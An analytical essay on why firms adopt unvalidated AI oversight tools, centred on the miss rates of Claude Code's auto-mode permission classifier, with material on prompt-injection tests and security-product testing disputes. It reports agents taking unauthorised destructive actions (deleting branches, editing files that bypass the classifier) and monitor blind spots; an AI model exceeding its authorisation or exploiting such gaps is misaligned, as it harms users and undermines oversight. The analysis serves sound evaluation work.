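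Customers notice an oversight tool's false alarms, but its misses can stay hidden, so the tool is partly an experience good and partly a credence good. A seller who wants to keep customers happy therefore has a reason to raise the threshold for an alarm, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Kezendirane gave the small monitor two prompts, one of which raised no false alarms but missed most of the cheats. A customer who didn't know which cases were cheats could easily prefer that prompt.

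Some AI security companies sell both testing and protection, so, like a mechanic, they could find the weaknesses in a customer's AI agent and then sell the remedy. In August 2026 Fortinet announced that it would buy one such company, Virtue AI. Kerravala (2026) reports in *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* that Virtue AI's products include automated testing of AI systems and protection while they run. This combination is a reason to want an independent test, though it isn't evidence that Fortinet or anyone else exaggerates the need for its products.

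### Copying other buyers

A firm that can't judge a tool may look at what other firms have bought. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can lead a whole population to the wrong choice even if everyone reasons well.

In their model, applied to an oversight tool, the tool is either worth adopting or not, with equal chances. Each firm runs a private trial that has, say, a 70% chance of giving the right answer. Firms decide one after another, and each sees what earlier firms decided but not how their trials went. The first firm follows its own trial. The second does the same if its trial agrees with the first firm's decision, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both adopt, the third firm should adopt too, even after a bad trial of its own, because two adoptions outweigh one bad trial.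 Every later firm is in the same position. This is an informational cascade, in which adoptions after the second add no evidence that the tool is worth adopting.

The formula in Bikhchandani and colleagues, taken to a long line of firms, gives the chance of settling on the wrong choice:

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) ÷ [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

If each firm's trial is right 70% of the time, a firm that also watches what other firms choose will still be wrong about 25% of the time. A firm that relied only on its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the whole industry hardly helps. If 101 firms published their trial results and followed the majority of those results, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

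Trials of oversight tools are probably right less than 70% of the time, since a short trial reveals false alarms more readily than misses. If a trial is right only 55% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 43%. But cascades are fragile because little information supports them, so one credible public test could change many firms' minds.

Cascades don't require rivalry. Hospitals in different cities could all copy one another into buying a bad monitor without competing for a single patient.

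Firms may also buy a tool because having it looks responsible. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt practices outsiders regard as proper because this brings them support, whether or not the practices improve their work. Such organisations also tend to avoid close evaluation, which might show that a practice does little. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described in 1983 how organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. Laws and powerful partners push them in the same direction, they imitate each other when unsure what works, and their professional staff share training and norms.

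Pressure to appear legitimate could come from a large customer that requires its suppliers to have "AI monitoring", or from a nervous security chief who copies a better-known company. This pressure also explains why a firm might still have no error rates years after it adopted a tool, since a firm that bought the tool for appearances had little reason to measure them. The two-firm game can't easily explain this, because a head start is temporary.

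### Why oversight tools are especially exposed

These mechanisms could apply to many products, but they are likely to be stronger for oversight tools. A firm that buys unreliable servers finds out when they crash, but a monitor gives no signal when it misses an event. Even when people discover the damage, they may not trace it back to the monitor. The firm then bears less of the harm its choice causes, which lowers *h*.

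When a firm tells customers and insurers that it has installed a monitor, they can confirm this far more easily than they can check the monitor's miss rate. The firm therefore gets some of the benefit of a good monitor as soon as it installs any monitor, even one that works poorly.

A firm may also need the tool to ship a profitable product. Without the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, Anthropic would have to offer a slower product or a riskier one. Testing the classifier for longer therefore delays the launch, and the lost sales may be much larger than the price of the tool.

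### Competition between AI companies

In 2019, Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that an AI company that cuts safety spending to develop faster improves its own place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut too. The companies can all end up in roughly the same places as before, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues consider development responsible only if the risk is tolerable and there is enough evidence for the estimate of that risk. By that standard, a company that relies on an unvalidated monitor when it launches a system falls short even if the monitor turns out to be good.

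"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to payoffs in the two-firm game: both sides gain a lot from cooperating, a company that waits alone loses little, a company that goes ahead without waiting gains little, and everyone suffers badly if nobody waits.

Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. In the game, that means raising *h* above 20. They also note that first movers don't always have an advantage, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the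 more pessimistic scenarios. The paper is theoretical and covers AI systems in general, so it can't show how much pressure companies feel when they choose a monitor.

Seven years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same pressure from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute, and called for slower improvement in what AI models can do. AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face hack had persuaded him. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. That would include time to find out whether the safeguards work.

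The essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same.

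It makes sense that companies accepted evaluators before limits on pace, because evaluators needn't delay a launch, so a company can accept them without giving rivals a head start. Evaluators also let each company know whether the others are waiting, which the repeated version of the game requires. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same, which in the game corresponds to a firm offering to swap 40 for 50.

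However, an agreement to wait may conflict with competition law, which restricts what rivals can agree to do. The same article contends that uncertainty about the law already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is likely to lead to bad outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself.

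Amodei's proposal could reflect self-interest as well as worry, because a company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order. The description of the race could still be accurate, and critics and executives agree on it. But the essay is mostly about the pace of AI development, so applying it to the choice of a monitor is an inference, though a reasonable one.

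### The market for guardrails

The clearest sign of demand for AI monitoring products is the prices companies have paid for the start-ups that make them. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, published in or before autumn 2025, lists eight purchases by security and networking companies over 18 months.

| Buyer | Start-up | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
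| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million (estimate) |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million |

Acquisitions continued in 2026. Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey, which controls the connections between AI agents and other software, and OpenAI announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, which tests AI models and agents for weaknesses (Curry, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security*). OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into its platform for corporate AI agents, making the safety tool part of the sales pitch for the agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes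 this as part of a push to help business customers reduce the risks of using AI. HiddenLayer raised $100 million from investors in September, partly to protect AI coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*).

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, says the buyers wanted talent and a faster route to market, but most of all wanted to avoid being the only major security company without an AI security product to talk about. That motive is close to competitive adoption pressure, although fear of looking out of date would also fit DiMaggio and Powell's account. This is an analyst's reading of why companies sell these tools, and it doesn't show why a bank or a hospital uses them.

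The prices also look smaller next to the buyers' total spending. Palo Alto Networks spent $29 billion on CyberArk, Chronosphere and Protect AI together, by Curry's account, and only about 2% of that went to Protect AI. A company of this size could afford to buy a guardrail start-up on the chance that customers would want one, without being sure how well the product worked.

The acquisitions may change how users adopt the tools. Forrester tells security chiefs that AI model scanning and prompt filtering are coming to platforms they already use. A customer might then get a guardrail when it renews its firewall contract, without separately deciding to adopt it. Forrester suggests asking vendors about features, bundling, service agreements, support and pricing, but its list of questions doesn't include error rates.

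### Competition, cost or liability

The direct evidence that competition drives firms to adopt unvalidated oversight tools is weak. The economic models show that competition could have this effect. Executives and their critics describe a race in AI development, and an analyst describes one among security vendors. None of this isolates the effect of competition on a firm's decision whether to rely on a monitor, and at least two other causes would produce much the same behaviour.

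Human review is expensive, and it can become more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the cost of keeping human reviewers alert. As a simplified example, suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at 10 cents, and the firm can tell that the reviewer skipped it only when an error gets through, in which case it withholds the pay. If one case in 100 contains an error, a careless reviewer loses the pay once in 100 cases, so the firm has to offer at least $10 a case to make care worthwhile. At one error in 1,000, it has to offer at least $100. Some firms will sensibly give up on human review and accept occasional failures, and a monopolist would have the same reason to do so.

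An organization can adopt an unvalidated AI tool without competitive pressure. METR relied on unvalidated AI analysts to investigate the Hugging Face hack, even though it had no product to launch ahead of a rival.

In the game, a firm that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to wait for tests. But liability can also give a firm a reason to adopt an untested tool, if a court or an insurer treats buying a monitor as evidence of care, whatever the monitor's miss rate. Suppose a firm would normally bear 25 of the 30 in harm, but only 10 if it could show that it had installed a tool. It would then adopt the untested tool to reduce its liability.

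Comparing firms in different situations would provide better evidence. If competition is the main cause, firms with close rivals should adopt sooner than similar firms without them, and adoption should jump after a rival's launch. If cost is the main cause, adoption should rise as human review becomes more expensive. If liability is the main cause, adoption should change when the law or insurance terms change. For now, competition is a plausible contributing cause, but the evidence that it speeds up the release of AI products is stronger than the evidence that it affects the choice of oversight tools.

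### How competition and early use can help

Competition can also improve quality. Askell and colleagues note that when customers have accurate information about safety, they avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, and companies that sell such products lose their reputations. In the two-firm game, a firm that launched without test results would win less of the market if customers cared about those results. If the early firm won only 55, both firms would wait.

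Amodei thinks something like this already happens between AI companies and calls it a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and sees the race to the top as a counterweight.

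That is a first-hand account, but it comes from the head of a company that benefits from the story, and it concerns practices that recruits can see. A company could copy the visible part of a practice, such as having a monitor, and leave out the tests. The race to the top would help with validation only if recruits and customers asked for miss rates and could check them.

There is some experimental evidence that better information helps buyers of credence goods. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) reports a field experiment in which online ratings helped customers find sellers who did appropriate work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filtered out untrustworthy reviews. But customers who told the seller what they thought they needed, based on unreliable information, paid more on average. An advertised detection rate measured on someone else's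 test set could be similarly unreliable. Ratings would probably help less with oversight tools than with repairs, because a customer who rates a guardrail highly may not know what it missed.

The stronger argument for adopting early is that real use produces data a laboratory can't. Anthropic could measure auto mode's false alarms on 10,000 real actions only because its employees were already using the agent for real work. Kerravala argues that testing AI agents before launch is not enough, because their behaviour can change with each model update, new tool or added data source. Attackers also change their methods. A firm that insisted on knowing a tool's full error rate before anyone used it would never adopt it.

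This argument supports early use better than it supports early reliance. A firm learns what the tool misses only if somebody checks a sample of what it let through, and a busy firm can easily put that off. A firm could get much of the same data without accepting the tool prematurely by having it record what it would have blocked while people keep making the decisions. But the firm would still have to pay its reviewers, and its agent couldn't work unattended, so it would give up the head start that made early adoption attractive.

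## An AI approval tool from preview to default

In March 2026 auto mode was an optional preview, and Anthropic recommended running it in isolated environments. By mid-August it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic published error rates at both points, and outside researchers tested the tool in between. This record shows fairly precisely how much anyone outside the company could know about the tool when it became a default.

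Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the preview, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous, and ambiguity turned out to be the classifier's main difficulty.

### What reaches the classifier

Claude Code sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Actions that only read or search run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because programmers can usually review and undo them with version control software, which keeps earlier versions of each file. The classifier's two-stage check covers everything else, including web requests, changes outside the project and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

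A dangerous action can therefore get through if the classifier wrongly allows it, or if it belongs to a tier that the classifier never checks.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user would approve. The company's incident log includes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server, and another that tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose to do as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

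### The March figures

Anthropic tested the complete tool on three sets of actions. The confidence intervals here follow from the published figures, if the cases are independent.

| Test set | Cases | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real actions | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | 4% to 7% |

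The false alarm rate is well established, at least for Anthropic's employees, but the miss rate on real overeager actions is uncertain. The tool missed 17 per cent of 52 such actions, or about nine, so it could plausibly let through anywhere from one dangerous action in eleven to nearly one in three. The range for data leaks is much narrower because Anthropic could generate as many leaks as it wanted, but invented leaks may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

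The set has only 52 cases because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice it. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. As with METR's reward hacks, the cases that nobody noticed are missing, so the true miss rate could lie outside the interval.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It says that in most of the misses, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

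### An independent stress test

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focused on this weakness. It used 128 requests for four routine chores: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named their targets, how many items matched and how much damage a mistake could do. Fixed rules determined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch. The authorised items sat beside very similar ones, such as a colleague's job with almost the same name.

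The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them exceeded what the user had authorised. Auto mode stopped 27 of these and missed 115, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 160 actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
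| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The skipped edits explain part of the result. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited those files directly. It wasn't trying to evade the classifier. In ordinary programming a bad edit to a project file is easy to reverse, so skipping these edits matters most where project files control live systems, as in some infrastructure and data projects.

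Even without those edits, the classifier blocked only 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked, and it blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Taken together, its decisions on these tasks carried almost no information about what the user had allowed. The 32% figure is a little inflated, because the agent retried some blocked commands one by one and each retry could count as another false alarm. But auto mode also had little practical benefit. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 38 with no permission checks.

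Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose borderline cases. They are right, and 81% shouldn't be read as the miss rate in everyday use. However, they describe the 17% as a figure for production traffic, when it comes from the 52 selected actions. Together, the two results show how strongly the error rates depend on the kind of request. A company whose staff give agents precise instructions could see far fewer misses than one whose staff write "clean up the old jobs" on a system they share with other teams.

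The study covered only one agent model and simulated systems, with a single run per request. Claude Opus judged whether each action was authorised, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The results also describe the tool as it was in April. By September, according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier ran by default on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and had a much longer list of actions to block. Because of these changes, which may well have lowered the miss rate, neither the March nor the April figures measure the current tool. Most edits inside the project folder still skipped the classifier.

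### The August evidence

Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) on 7 August. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect a week later. It applied to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another default. Anthropic wrote that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

The largest was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

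The classifier also caught all but six of the commands the testers caught. Having both check every command would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, so requiring approval from reviewers like these adds almost nothing to the classifier.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have hurt them. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, which could have made them more alert or more trusting. A programmer working on a company's live database might do much better than 13.6%.

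The commands were obvious, which makes the human result look worse because people missed something they should have found easy. It probably also makes the classifier look better than it is. The classifier's known weakness is deciding whether a user has agreed to a risky action, and a dangerous command dropped into an unrelated session seldom raises that question. The 89% is therefore consistent with the much lower catch rate in Ji and colleagues' test, and neither figure can replace the other.

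Anthropic published no false alarm rate for this experiment. The March rate of 0.4% suggests that auto mode didn't reach 89% just by blocking nearly everything, but Anthropic had changed the classifier since then.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but testers who click through requests quickly may also get through more of them, which would make the later figure partly a reflection of which testers were left.

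For the second test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

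The headline fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, is weaker evidence because it combines the held-out attacks with the ones Anthropic had used to improve the tool. Anthropic does not report the number of attacks or the effect on false alarms, and it warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

The third test used real sessions from May and June from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, based on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

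These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they were more sensitive to long unattended runs, the share would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. Dividing the number of harmful sessions by all sessions would remove this problem.

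It wouldn't remove the others. Users still had to choose auto mode at the time, so those who did may have worked on different tasks or taken other precautions. The grader was also a model, and Anthropic gives no sample sizes or error rates for it. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic examined, which is mildly reassuring, but users choosing auto mode for themselves could also produce that pattern.

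The experiment with testers is the strongest of the three because people and the classifier judged the same commands. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the classifier is much better than an inattentive person at stopping obviously dangerous commands.

### The commercial case

Anthropic is open about auto mode's commercial benefits. An agent that has to wait for permission can't work through the night, and the company says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. Among the Team and Enterprise customers that adopted it, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review). Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the computing the classifier uses.

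The 25% difference comes from comparing users, so some of it may exist because busy programmers adopted auto mode first. It also counts changes without measuring their quality. But removing interruptions very likely speeds up work, which gives Anthropic a reason unrelated to the tool's error rates to make it a default.

Gusto, a customer that Anthropic quotes, reports that the classifier blocks something in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the tool is "doing real work". It may be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

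The announcement also compares auto mode with Auto-review, the equivalent tool in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested both against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

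Most of that difference comes from the models. With no approval tool running, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked, whereas auto mode had almost none to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that the results mainly measure the underlying models, and adds in a footnote that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review.

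A score of zero also doesn't mean that attacks can't succeed. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 independent cases, and the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher got past auto mode in a small number of trials, using a case the evaluation hadn't included.

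A comparison with a rival's product shows that Anthropic thinks customers consider approval tools when choosing an agent. This fits the adoption game, but the announcement doesn't show that pressure from OpenAI determined when auto mode became the default.

### Other apps in October

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default on every plan for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor in recent versions of Claude Code. On 22 October, Anthropic added a note to its August announcement, saying that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

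Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* explains that users of these apps can now give Claude tasks to carry out, as well as chat with it. The mistakes that matter may be quite different from those in programming. For example, users can't recall an email sent to the wrong client the way they can restore a file with version control.

The October note says that Anthropic used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the data in the announcement are specific to Claude Code. Anthropic may have tested auto mode in its other apps privately. On the published evidence, though, its use there is a clearer case of premature acceptance than the August change, because the available figures come from a different kind of work.

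The tool also continues to change. In its release notes, Anthropic (2026) lists frequent adjustments to auto mode through October and November, some of which it later reversed. Since 15 October, customers' logs can show which decisions came from the classifier, so customers can find out how the tool performs for them by having someone check a sample of the actions it allowed.

### Compared with the review it replaced

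The best argument that Anthropic didn't accept auto mode too early is that it mostly didn't replace careful review. By August users were approving 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain commands run without a request. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so it checks some commands that would have run unreviewed in manual mode.

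For people who had switched approval requests off, even a classifier with a 30% miss rate is much better than no check. Anthropic had also made manual approval the default without publishing its miss rate. Insisting on better figures for the classifier would have left users with manual approval, which was later found to catch about one in seven obvious dangers.

The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people had stopped paying attention. If nearly all requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The evidence for inattention comes from the experiment with testers and the requests that users had switched off.

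A lower miss rate also doesn't guarantee less harm, because agents do more when nobody interrupts them. In the experiment, people missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. At those rates, agents in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions before more of them got through than under manual approval. This wide margin could disappear on requests as ambiguous as those in Ji and colleagues' test. People might do badly on those requests too, but Ji and colleagues compared auto mode with having no checks, not with human reviewers.

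For the typical Claude Code user, the August default looks justified. Anthropic had run a preview, measured the tool against the review it would replace and published the result before making the switch. The miss rate in ordinary use was still uncertain, but the classifier was probably much better than what most users were doing, and knowing that was enough for this decision.

Careful reviewers may still be worse off with auto mode, as Anthropic conceded in March, and an average across 1,053 testers is weak evidence about them. They can switch back to manual mode, and those who had already set it as their default kept it, but careful new users have to know that the option exists.

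The defence of auto mode, which compares it with a tired programmer clicking "approve", is weakest for high-stakes systems. A hospital or a bank can instead require a second person to sign off, or keep the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space from which it can't reach live systems. None of the August tests compared auto mode with arrangements like these. Anthropic still advises keeping human review for high-stakes systems, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

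That advice relies on users to recognise a high-stakes task and review it attentively, and Anthropic's own evidence suggests many of them don't. The same evidence hints that people pay more attention when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, since users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. A company can keep auto mode for routine work and add rules that require a human decision on a few important actions, such as releasing code to customers. People may take those requests more seriously because they are rare, though the August tests didn't cover that combination.

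## Cybersecurity products whose buyers cannot check the claims

In the experiment that made the best case for auto mode, the researchers knew how many dangerous commands the classifier had missed because they had planted every one. But a company that buys security software can count only the attacks the software reports, not the ones it misses, so it can't calculate a miss rate. Companies have bought such products in large numbers since the 1990s, and for much of that time buyers, sellers and testers have argued about how well the products work.

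### Why misses stay hidden

Many of these products are endpoint protection software, which runs on each laptop or server and looks for malicious programs or behaviour. If it misses an intruder, the company may never find out, or may find out only months later when stolen data turns up for sale.

A trial of a few weeks before purchase doesn't help much, because few real attacks are likely to happen in that time. If there are two and the product catches both, its true miss rate could still be as high as 78%. The buyer can instead test the product on known malware, but the seller may have used the same samples to build it. Attackers can also buy the product and alter their malware until it gets through, so a measured miss rate may be wrong a few months later.

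Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates the defender's problem with invented numbers. In the example, a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with ten million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, and so has probably not found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from the stated hours.) The example concerns flaws in software, but a detector built from known attacks has a similar problem with an attack that only one person has discovered.

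Some sellers admit that many customers can't judge their products. CrowdStrike, a large security company, says on its website that most organisations can't accurately assess security products on their own. In *The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026*, a survey by another seller, Sophos, 43% of respondents said they lacked the skills or knowledge to assess sellers effectively.

### What buyers rely on instead

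Anderson applied Akerlof's argument about used cars to security products and added that the person who chooses a product often isn't the one who suffers when it fails. Managers knowingly buy second-rate products from famous companies because they are then less likely to be fired if something goes wrong.

Anderson also explained why sellers release software before it is secure. In markets where the first product to attract users tends to keep them, it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". This argument from competition is theoretical and covers software in general. Anderson's evidence on liability is more concrete. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the burden of proof was on the bank in the US but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. US banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud, apparently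 because they had a reason to spend the money well.

Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) examined how companies choose security products. Its author, the consultant Joseph Hubback, confidentially interviewed more than 100 people between April and September 2020. About half were chief information security officers (CISOs), who run a company's defences, and the others included sellers, testers and regulators. Ninety percent of the interviewees thought the technology was less effective than it needed to be. The interviewees did not use a common definition of effectiveness, and many said they hadn't thought about the question before.

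One chief technology officer estimated that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool works because they only want to meet a compliance requirement, that 19% look more closely, and that 1% run a full set of tests. Other interviewees broadly agreed, though the figures are one person's guess. More than half of the chief information security officers said, without being asked, that they relied on their peers' opinions. If the guess is roughly right, most of those peers haven't tested the product either, so their choices could easily start an informational cascade.

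The interviews support the two-firm game more directly than any evidence from the AI market. A buyer that insists on thorough tests pays more and deploys later than its competitors. A telecommunications CISO put the cost of each detailed set of tests at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A seller that spends longer on quality reaches the market later. Debate Security calls both first-mover disadvantages. It contrasts private companies with secure government agencies, which face no commercial pressure and test products far more thoroughly.

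But secure agencies also face more dangerous enemies, which may be why they test more. Interviewees also described causes that would exist even without competition. A banking CISO said that regulators are satisfied if a bank buys the industry-standard products, and a chairman said that boards just want to be "in the pack". Hubback's sample was not random, and Garrison Technology, which sells security products, paid for Hubback's time. The interviewees who saw a problem all agreed that its cause was economic, but only after Hubback suggested it.

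A seller confident in its product could promise to pay customers if the product fails. Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties* (2020), examined 15 such promises and found that they transferred little risk to the seller. The promises were still somewhat useful because, to write the exclusions, sellers had to be open about what their products couldn't do.

### The dispute over independent tests

Buyers could learn from independent tests what they can't find out themselves, but somebody has to pay for the tests, and the tester needs a copy of the product. NSS Labs, a company in Austin, Texas, tested individual products privately for sellers. It also compared competing products at its own expense and sold the reports.

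In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test its endpoint product, Falcon, in private. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate, and more testing didn't settle the argument. NSS Labs then announced that it would include Falcon in a public comparison. CrowdStrike declined to take part, so NSS Labs got the software through one of CrowdStrike's customers.

On 10 February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop NSS Labs from presenting its test results at a major security conference four days later. CrowdStrike argued that the tests were unreliable and that NSS Labs had induced the customer to break its Falcon licence, which barred outsiders from using the product and prohibited "any competitive analysis". NSS Labs replied that it had never agreed to those terms and had not used anything from the private tests.

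In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to delay NSS Labs' publication of its test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon product. It held that the public had a strong interest in the results and that CrowdStrike could rebut any errors publicly. It also found that a delay would hurt NSS Labs more than publication would hurt CrowdStrike, because buyers have little use for results on last year's products. The court cited a 2016 law that voids standard contract terms restricting customers from assessing a product's performance. NSS Labs published the results the next day and gave Falcon a "caution" rating.

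The court had described the results as "likely true", but NSS Labs withdrew them in 2019 as part of a confidential settlement. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* reports that NSS Labs said the test had been incomplete and Falcon's prevention features had not been properly switched on. Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the retraction was an engineering judgement and how much was a concession to end the lawsuit. Buyers had had access to the published independent results for two years before NSS Labs withdrew them.

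In September 2018, NSS Labs had itself sued CrowdStrike, two other sellers (Symantec and ESET) and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). AMTSO's members are mostly sellers but include testers. That May, it had adopted a standard that requires testers to show sellers the test plan in advance but doesn't prescribe a test method. NSS Labs alleged that the sellers had agreed to boycott testers who refused to follow the standard, and to write licences that forbade comparative tests. It argued that sellers with advance notice could tune their products to the test.

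AMTSO answered that tests are fairer when testers and sellers communicate, and that its standard stopped testers from offering private advantages to sellers who paid more. CrowdStrike called NSS Labs a "pay-to-play" business that obtained products by fraud, and pointed to other laboratories that had tested Falcon. According to SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry*, an NSS Labs employee had belonged to the group that developed AMTSO's standard.

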